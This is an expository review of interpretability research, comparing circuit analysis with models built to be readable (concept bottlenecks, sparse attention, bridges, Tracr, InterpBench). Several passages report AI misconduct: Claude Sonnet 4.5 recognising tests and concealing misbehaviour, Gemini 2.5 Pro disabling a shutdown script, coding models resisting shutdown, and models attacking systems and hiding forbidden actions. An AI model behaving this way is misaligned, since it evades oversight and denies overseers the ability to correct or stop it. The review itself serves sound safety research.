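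Circuit analysis can test an explanation by intervening on the model. This gives stronger evidence than a plausible label, but several explanations may pass the same test. Suppose the route through Texas adds 4 to the logit of "Austin" and the direct link from Dallas adds 1. After the swap to California, "Sacramento" gets 4 and "Austin" keeps 1, so the answer changes. The answer would also change if the direct link added 3, but the Texas route would then supply 57% of the original "Austin" logit instead of 80%. We can't tell from the successful swap which share is correct. Whole circuits can be even more ambiguous, as with the two nearly separate circuits found for the Mary-and-John task.

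*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) also warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it had not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The paper recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives.

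This criticism applies less to the Dallas finding than to most. A random network would not answer "Austin", and a change that produces "Sacramento", out of tens of thousands of possible tokens, is unlikely to be luck. A list of features that merely look relevant lacks this kind of evidence. For concept bottlenecks, shuffling the names would be a useful control, because a score that stays the same after the shuffle is no evidence that the names are right.

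### Comparisons on practical tasks

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a debugging claim can be refuted only if it has a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. It argues that many current mechanistic explanations fall short because a supposed feature may behave like a correlated direction instead of a stable component. Steerling-8B's concepts do well on predictability at the last step, while attribution graphs do less well because their predictions get much worse many layers after a change.

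*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested whether mechanistic methods could correct a language model's mistakes and found that they could not, even though the model's internal representations were almost perfect. One method used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and set those most closely linked to hazards to once or twice their average activation in true-positive cases. The result fits Madsen and colleagues' warning, made about probes, that a model may contain the right information without using it. Finding that information, or even a feature for it, therefore does not guarantee that the mistake can be corrected.

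Training units on named concepts may make them better controls. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared ordinary autoencoders with a version that adds such units, in models that work with images. In one variant of LLaVA, which takes images and text and writes text, the concept version scored 33% higher on interpretability. In the image generator UnCLIP, steering with concept units gave better pictures than steering with ordinary features, which often produced noisy ones. Steering sometimes failed with either kind. Because the paper compared units, it doesn't show which kind of trace better explains how a model reached its answer.

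For text, the Backpack experiments on gender bias come closer to comparing the two approaches on debugging. Editing the Backpack's word senses worked much better than editing an ordinary transformer. But the experiments involved only one simple kind of edit to the ordinary transformer, so a better post-hoc method might have narrowed the gap.

### Who pays for an explanation

Post-hoc analysis leaves the model unchanged, so people who want an explanation have to work it out one behaviour at a time. At two hours of expert reading per attribution graph, 1,000 prompts would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Each new model also needs its own transcoders, however many prompts are studied.

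With a concept bottleneck, the developer must first label the training text and train the extra module. Any loss of capability then affects every user, including those who never look at an explanation. Once the model is built, explaining one more output takes very little work. This could suit a bank that has to account for every loan decision, provided the concepts cover what customers and regulators ask about. A laboratory investigating three incidents would probably do better to analyse an ordinary model.

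Automation is shifting this balance. Patel and colleagues had their system annotate 1,000 attribution graphs for completions of Wikipedia text, then used a language model to flag the ones a person should look at. They present this only as a proof of concept, but if it works reliably, post-hoc explanations of everyday outputs could take much less work. The case for building transformers to be interpretable would then have to rest more on the quality of the explanations than on the effort saved.

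Weight-sparse models take far more compute to train than dense models, and researchers still have to find and interpret each circuit.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team said it was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. The obstacles it lists include superposition, the self-repair that spoils causal tests, and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders and similar methods. It also thinks most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, such as long written reasoning and agents that take many actions.

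Nanda's team now picks a goal relevant to making advanced AI safe, then a "proxy task", which is a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. It adopted this approach because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. During the first half of 2024, the team made its autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more from practical tests. The team had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's decision, Nanda says the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. They did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

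In one of the team's main examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, which didn't require a full account of how the model recognised tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that the subtracted direction might itself contain concepts related to misbehaviour and so cause some of it, though the team doubts that this happened.

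In another case, the team relied on the model's written reasoning and behaviour, without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not extend beyond Gemini.

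Google DeepMind acknowledged some progress on inherently interpretable models, but saw no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for the most capable ones. That judgement still looks right for weight-sparse training, but is less convincing for concept modules, which Guide Labs demonstrated at 8 billion parameters two months later. Madsen and colleagues calculate that a module of the same design would account for less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models. But parameter count is only part of the cost, and the module explains only the last step, which falls short of the full reverse-engineering some people hoped for.

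### Anthropic's similar account

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a comparable shift by Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In the year before the update, it moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

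One of Lindsey's reasons is that outside observers may be becoming less able to tell what models are thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens one of Google DeepMind's recommendations from a year earlier, to try reading a model's written reasoning before anything more elaborate. The Gemini investigation succeeded because the model had written down its confusion, and investigators would have much less to read if a model kept such reasoning internal.

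Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted and what in its situation led to the decision. A list of contributions to the final logits would seldom answer these questions, because they are about intermediate steps.

Some newer tools recover intermediate steps without showing how one leads to the next. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic describes an improved version of its Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. In Anthropic's tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate variables that a model used in its reasoning. On the Dallas question, a tool like this might show "Texas" in a middle layer. Further experiments would be needed to show where "Texas"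 came from and whether the answer depended on it.

### The case for continuing ambitious work

Google DeepMind calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want everyone to abandon it. The team admits the most important discoveries may come from exploration whose value nobody could have predicted. Its members disagree about how much of this work to do, but they think it already attracts researchers more than its results justify.

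A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thinks this kind of planning steers people away from important science. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them. These examples leave out the curious people whose ideas led nowhere, but the team's practice of checking after two weeks whether an exploratory project is working does have this drawback. The team replies that researchers can choose to continue after the check, and that work such as developing new architectures needs longer periods.

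*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how the new approach measures success. Interpretability methods have overhead that competing black-box methods don't, so interpretability work survives by outperforming those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. The post's example is a tool that describes activations in words. Its descriptions may include thoughts the model never had, and no one can trace which part of an activation produced them. The warning about measuring only performance is fair, but Google DeepMind also counts a correct prediction about a model as a practical test. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model would pass such a test, because researchers used it to predict mistakes they had not yet seen the model make.

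Partial understanding of a model is also not enough to rule out deception. Nanda says that interpretability researchers used to hope they could reverse-engineer a model fully enough to be certain it contained no deception. That would require accounting for nearly everything the model does, whereas one revealing signal may be enough to catch a deceptive model. Nanda's team considers ruling out deception too narrow a goal to organise the field around.

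Cammarata thinks complete understanding has become more realistic because researchers can study a network's own neurons directly instead of first training a second model to untangle them. The essay reports that retrained versions of InceptionV1 stayed broadly readable across a 300-fold range of sizes, and that language models with up to trillions of parameters gave results similar to those from Qwen3-32B. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest suggests that ambitious interpretability still has backers outside the teams that have moved away from it, though it is little evidence that the neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes.

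An experiment that Google DeepMind praises could be adapted to test these hopes. Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. One could train the same goal into an ordinary model and a concept-bottleneck model of similar ability, give each to several teams, and compare how quickly the teams find the goal and how well they predict the model's behaviour on new prompts. The organisers should withhold the training data, at least at first, because the original data contained some obviously suspicious documents, so a team could succeed with little more than a good search.

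## Combining construction and circuit analysis

Researchers can combine circuit analysis with building interpretable models in four ways. They can simplify a trained model before tracing its circuits, train a readable model to imitate an opaque one layer by layer, build models with known circuits to test their tools, or use circuit analysis to check a model's built-in explanations. Simplifying models and testing tools have produced the most results so far. Hardly anyone has used circuit analysis to check the explanations from concept bottlenecks.

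### Making attention sparse after training

A softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so an ordinary attention head takes at least a little information from every earlier token. Anyone tracing how a feature at one token influenced a feature at another has many small contributions to sort through. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned existing models until most of these connections were gone. They put a gate on each one:

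$$A_{t,s} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_t \cdot k_s)\big), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, a_{t,s}\, v_s.$$

Here $a_{t,s}$ is the usual attention weight, and the gate $A_{t,s}$ is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). The gate is more likely to open when the query matches the key well. For example, the probability is 88% if their dot product is 2 and 2% if it is −4. Suppose a head at the final "to" gives weights of 0.6 to "Mary", 0.3 to "John" and 0.1 to "store". If only the gate for "Mary" is open, the head passes on 0.6 times that token's value and nothing from the others. The remaining weights are not rescaled to sum to 1, so a head with all its gates closed contributes nothing.

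Training closes as many gates as it can without letting the loss rise above a limit $\tau$:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell| + \lambda\,(\mathrm{loss}-\tau)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}\,|A_\ell|$ is the expected number of open gates in layer $\ell$. When the loss is above the limit, $\lambda$ grows and training concentrates on better predictions. When the loss is below it, $\lambda$ shrinks and training closes more gates. The researchers therefore choose an acceptable loss instead of guessing how strong the penalty should be.

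The table compares the original models with the sparse ones. For the sparse models, it lists the loss limits that Draye and colleagues set, and the actual losses after training were within 0.01 of these limits.

| Measure | Original | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 loss | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B loss | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| Open attention connections, GPT-2 | 100% | 0.22% |
| Open attention connections, OLMo-7B | 100% | 0.44% |
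| Heads needed to copy a string of letters, GPT-2 | 61 | 9 |

On a text of 64 tokens, a GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible connections, and 0.22% of them is about five. The loss of OLMo-7B, an open language model, rose by 0.04, so it typically gives the right token about 4% less probability than before. It also did nearly as well as the original on a range of benchmarks. In a preliminary test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the sparse version found hidden facts about as often as the dense one (91.9% against 91.8%).

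The fine-tuning took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B on a single H100, which is far less compute than training a weight-sparse model of similar ability would take. But the MLPs stay as dense as before, so interpreting them still requires transcoders or some other method.

### Smaller circuits and clearer graphs

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of each model's preference for the right answer. Depending on the task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections.

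The drop in connections is partly automatic, because a closed gate cannot belong to a circuit. The drop in heads is more informative but may also be overstated. The search ranked each component by its effect when patched alone, which works badly on models with redundant parts, such as GPT-2's backup name movers. A method that learns a mask over all components together would probably find smaller circuits in the original models and narrow the gap.

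The results for attribution graphs are more useful because they address a weakness of the graphs. In an ordinary model, dozens of heads may contribute to a single edge between two features. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and examined ten graphs. In the sparse model, accounting for 90% of an edge required, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens. This analysis took minutes per graph instead of hours because the closed gates didn't need to be checked.

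One example is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model continues with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer, and all five read the same token and wrote to the last position. The original model needed more than 40 heads for the same share. Draye and colleagues could also explain why the five heads attended to that token. Features for "opposite" and "large" shaped its keys, while features for bracketed text shaped the queries at the last position.

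### Which model does the circuit explain?

These circuits come from the fine-tuned model and are a poor guide to those in the original. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 and found that 40% to 50% were the same. Individual attention connections overlapped by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because they wanted to reorganise the computation into a simpler form rather than preserve the old circuit.

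Some of the difference may have nothing to do with sparsity. Different searches on the same unchanged model already find different circuits, and long fine-tuning could move a computation to other heads even without a sparsity penalty. A useful control would be to fine-tune GPT-2 for just as long with all its gates open, then measure the overlap again. Without it, we can't tell how much of the original circuit the gates displaced.

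The answer matters most to someone investigating a model already in use. If a deployed model leaks a password, a circuit found in its sparse successor is only a hypothesis about what happened, and researchers would have to test it by patching the original. Developers can avoid this problem by deploying the sparse model itself. This looks feasible because Draye and colleagues' software runs the gated attention only slightly less efficiently than a standard fast implementation.

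### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

A similar question applies to OpenAI's weight-sparse models, because they are new models and not simplified versions of existing ones. Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team tries to reduce this downside with bridges, which connect a sparse model to an existing dense one.

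Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates back. The decoder is a linear map. The encoder is a linear map that keeps only the largest values. There is a bridge before every attention block and every MLP. Gao and colleagues train the sparse model and the bridges together, and add three losses to the usual one for predicting text:

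1. **Translation.** The encoder should predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the decoder should do the reverse.
2. **Dense to sparse.** The dense model processes the text up to some block, the encoder translates its state, and the sparse model finishes. The final predictions should match those of the dense model alone.
3. **Sparse to dense.** The sparse model starts, and the dense model finishes from the decoded state. Again the predictions should match.

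If $h_i^{\mathrm{d}}$ is the dense model's state before block $i$, $f_i$ is the encoder and $S_{\ge i}$ is the rest of the sparse model, the dense-to-sparse loss is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^{\mathrm{d}},\; S_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i^{\mathrm{d}}))\big),$$

where $y^{\mathrm{d}}$ is the dense model's own output.

The mixed runs matter because a sparse model that only had to match the final output could compute it in any way. Because the switch can come before any block, the sparse model's state at each stage has to contain what the dense model needs to continue, and vice versa. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 ways to choose which model runs each block. Training covers only the combinations with a single switch, which Gao and colleagues describe as a first-order approximation to the full set.

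### What the bridges have shown

Gao and colleagues report two experiments on the same four-layer dense model. For each, they trained a sparse partner, pruned it to find a circuit, and picked by hand a channel that seemed important and had a clear meaning.

In the first experiment, the channel recorded whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. Suppose its value is 2 for a double quote and −2 for a single one. Switching from double to single then changes the value by −4. The researchers multiplied this difference by the bridge's weights for that channel, corrected for the different sizes of the two models' residual streams, and added the resulting vector to the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

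The other channel was strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which end in a colon. Changing it made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, where a new line should start, but the effect was weaker.

These experiments are evidence that the dense model stores both pieces of information along directions that the bridge can find, but not that it computes them in the same way as the sparse model. The bridges compare states only between blocks, and within a block, a sparse MLP and a dense MLP could turn the same input into the same output through quite different neurons. Researchers could also find a direction for the type of quotation mark without a sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a contrasting prompt. A useful experiment would test whether bridges steer the dense model better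 than this simpler method.

A stronger test would train several sparse partners for one dense model from different random starts. If their circuits agreed, the dense model's states would be constraining the explanation; otherwise, each circuit would be one of many consistent with those states. The post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports no results from bridges, but its released code includes bridge training, so other groups could run such a test.

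Everything beyond the two experiments is a proposal. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on text involving one important behaviour, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. This would need less compute than covering everything a large model does. But a bridged model trained on a narrow set of prompts would match the dense model only on similar prompts, and a developer worried about deception needs to know how the dense model behaves on prompts that nobody thought to include.

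They also suggest that sparse and dense models may share recurring circuit patterns, so researchers could study small sparse models to learn what to look for in large dense ones. So far the evidence is indirect. The tokens that sparse models predict poorly are mostly the same ones that dense models do, but two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

Anthropic has discussed making a trained model sparse by identifying its interference weights and removing them. Its work on a one-layer transformer suggests that this would still leave far too many connections to read.

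### Tracr: models compiled from programs

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2, so researchers can only check a search method on it indirectly. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, the compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, partly to solve this problem. A search method applied to a compiled model should recover the structure of the original program.

One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", it outputs 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled model, an MLP writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head in the next layer averages those numbers over all the positions so far. The model also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing. The correct circuit is therefore the first MLP and the second attention layer, and a search method that returns anything else is wrong.

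When the program compiled into a transformer is known, methods that try to recover more than a list of components can also be scored. The decompiler in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals, so a large share of the correct programs were written differently from the source.

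Compiled models are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own part of the residual stream, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model that counts "x" went from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. A model that sorts numbers also still worked almost perfectly after compression, but it stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version had used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described the model exactly, which defeats the purpose of compiling a model from a known program.

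### InterpBench: training a model to contain a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to implement circuits chosen in advance. The collection has 86 small models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit.

The starting point was an existing method, interchange intervention training. Researchers assign each step of a program to a part of the transformer, such as one attention head. During training, they replace a step's value with its value on another input, make the same replacement in the assigned part of the transformer, and penalise any difference between the program's output and the transformer's.

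This leaves a loophole. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$, and the part assigned to it, A, outputs exactly that. Two unassigned parts, B and C, output $x$ and $-x$, which cancel. Any swap of A's value gives the right result, so the model passes, even though B and C both affect the output. Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also swapping the values of unassigned parts and penalising any change in the output. For example, if $x$ is 1, the output should be 5, but giving B its value from an input of 5 raises the output to 9. Training would correct this.

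Swapping values outside the intended circuit had little effect on models trained with the extra penalty, but often changed the answer in models trained without it. The weights also look much more like those of ordinarily trained transformers than the weights Tracr produces.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare search methods, scoring each method by how reliably it ranked edges in the circuit above edges outside it. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them, and plain edge attribution patching did poorly. EAP-IG also had the best average scores in the MIB benchmark, which uses ordinary language models, so in this case at least, the results from artificial and ordinary models agreed.

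### Known units in a language model

The circuits in Tracr and InterpBench implement small algorithms rather than language modelling. The sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues is closer to a real language model. Nobody chose its circuits in advance, but only eight neurons in each MLP are active at a time, so the units that make up the MLP's output are known.

Korznikov and colleagues used these units to compare sparse autoencoders with transcoders. They gave each method as many features as the layer had neurons and measured how closely the features matched what the neurons write to the residual stream. On this measure, where a perfect match scores 1, the transcoder averaged 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465. The transcoder still scored higher when they changed how many features could be active and how the methods enforced sparsity.

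This is serious evidence against sparse autoencoders, because the conditions suited them unusually well. Every output was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list, as an autoencoder assumes, yet the autoencoder missed most of those vectors by a wide margin. One explanation is that an autoencoder only has to reconstruct a vector, which many lists of features can do. A transcoder also has to predict the vector from the MLP's input, which rules out more of those lists.

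Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim take a similar approach using weight-sparse models. They want to develop methods for describing individual weights now, then apply these methods to dense models once researchers find a good way to divide up those models' weights.

### Why success may not transfer

Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum requirement, not full validation. The InterpBench models are more realistic, but each performs only one task. A language model's components serve many purposes at once, and much of the difficulty of finding a circuit is separating those purposes. A method could score perfectly on InterpBench and still be unable to do this.

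Gupta and colleagues argue that failure is more informative than success, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with one task won't give faithful results in a large one. This is mostly reasonable, but some failures come from oddities of the artificial models. The InterpBench models had unusually small gradients, which could explain why plain edge attribution patching did so badly on them. The gradients may have been small because Gupta and colleagues trained the models until they passed every intervention test. ACDC's success on compiled transformers also depended on which replacement values it used.

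Even the known circuits hold only for certain interventions. In the InterpBench models, replacing the values of parts outside the intended circuit with averages has no effect, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) does. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

Artificial models are most useful for exposing one specific problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used one to expose the problem of hidden intermediate steps. If it had studied Claude 3.5 Haiku instead, nobody could have been sure that a step was missing.

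### Circuit analysis of models built to be readable

A model built to be interpretable still needs checking. Most published checks concern sparse models, and Drori's replication of OpenAI's work is the most thorough. Besides examining the nonsense task and the nodes that changed roles, Drori measured how much each node mattered in the full model and counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the pruned circuit. Every circuit examined lacked many of them. Drori does not treat this as decisive, because many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep activations within their normal range.

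The commenter who suggested adversarial ablation had seen similar problems with graphs from parameter decomposition. They added that the adversary must remove the same parts for every prompt in a batch, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

Sparse weights also don't guarantee one circuit per task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) includes circuit searches on three of OpenAI's released models, including a dense model and a sparse one with similar loss. The sparse model has 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million. Circuits for differently worded versions of a task overlapped little in both the sparse and dense models. Some of the differences between circuits could come from the search rather than the models. Still, a circuit found with one set of prompts may not cover the same task when it is worded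 differently.

Korznikov and colleagues had more encouraging results with sparse neurons. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", their model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability, and removing those neurons from the full model cut it to a fifth. Forcing a neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value made "eat" and "ate" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Of 15 other prompts, 14 had circuits that passed the same test with at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12. These circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain how attention brought the information about Jack to the end of the sentence.

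### Tracing how a concept becomes active

Concept bottlenecks seem to need circuit analysis most, since a list of concept contributions like Steerling-8B's doesn't show how each concept became active. Yet there seems to be no published study that traces a circuit into a concept layer.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) comes close to combining the two approaches, but in the opposite direction. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features in an opaque model, has another model label examples of them, and trains a bottleneck model on the results. The resulting models were more accurate and predicted concepts better than earlier bottleneck models. The paper acknowledges that the step from input to concepts remains a black box, and that the field has no systematic way to tell whether a model has learned a concept properly or relies on a spurious correlation.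 Limiting the number of concepts behind each decision reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it, since bottleneck models trained on random words still did much better than chance.

Researchers usually test for leakage by looking at what passes through the bottleneck. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts and measures the model's accuracy. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% with ten image categories. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, while a rival that uses continuous concept scores leaked strongly. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) proposes a measure based on information theory. These tests can show that a bottleneck leaks, but not which part of the network is responsible.

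Existing circuit methods could fill this gap if they used a concept's activation as the metric instead of a logit difference. For example, to test whether a "sports" concept also encodes gender, a researcher could write pairs of sentences such as "He scored twice in the second half" and "She scored twice in the second half". If the activation of "sports" is 0.70 for the first and 0.60 for the second, the concept depends on gender, and the researcher could use activation patching to find out how. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises the activation to 0.69, patching that head removes 90% of the difference.

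Routes around the named concepts are even easier to measure in Steerling-8B, because each logit is an exact sum. Suppose that changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the question about state capitals lowers the logit of "Austin" by 3.0, of which 1.2 comes from named concepts, 1.3 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the residual. Then 60% of the effect bypassed the named concepts. This may be fine, since the unnamed concepts exist to represent what the named ones leave out. But it would be a fault if the unnamed part were a second copy of "Texas", because deleting the named concept would then leave much of its influence in place. Patching the backbone could help settle this by showing whether the same heads feed both the named concept and the unnamed part.

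Such a trace would share the weaknesses of circuit analysis, including the possibility that several different circuits explain the same activation. But it would have a clearer target than most searches, because the designers said in advance what each named concept is supposed to mean.
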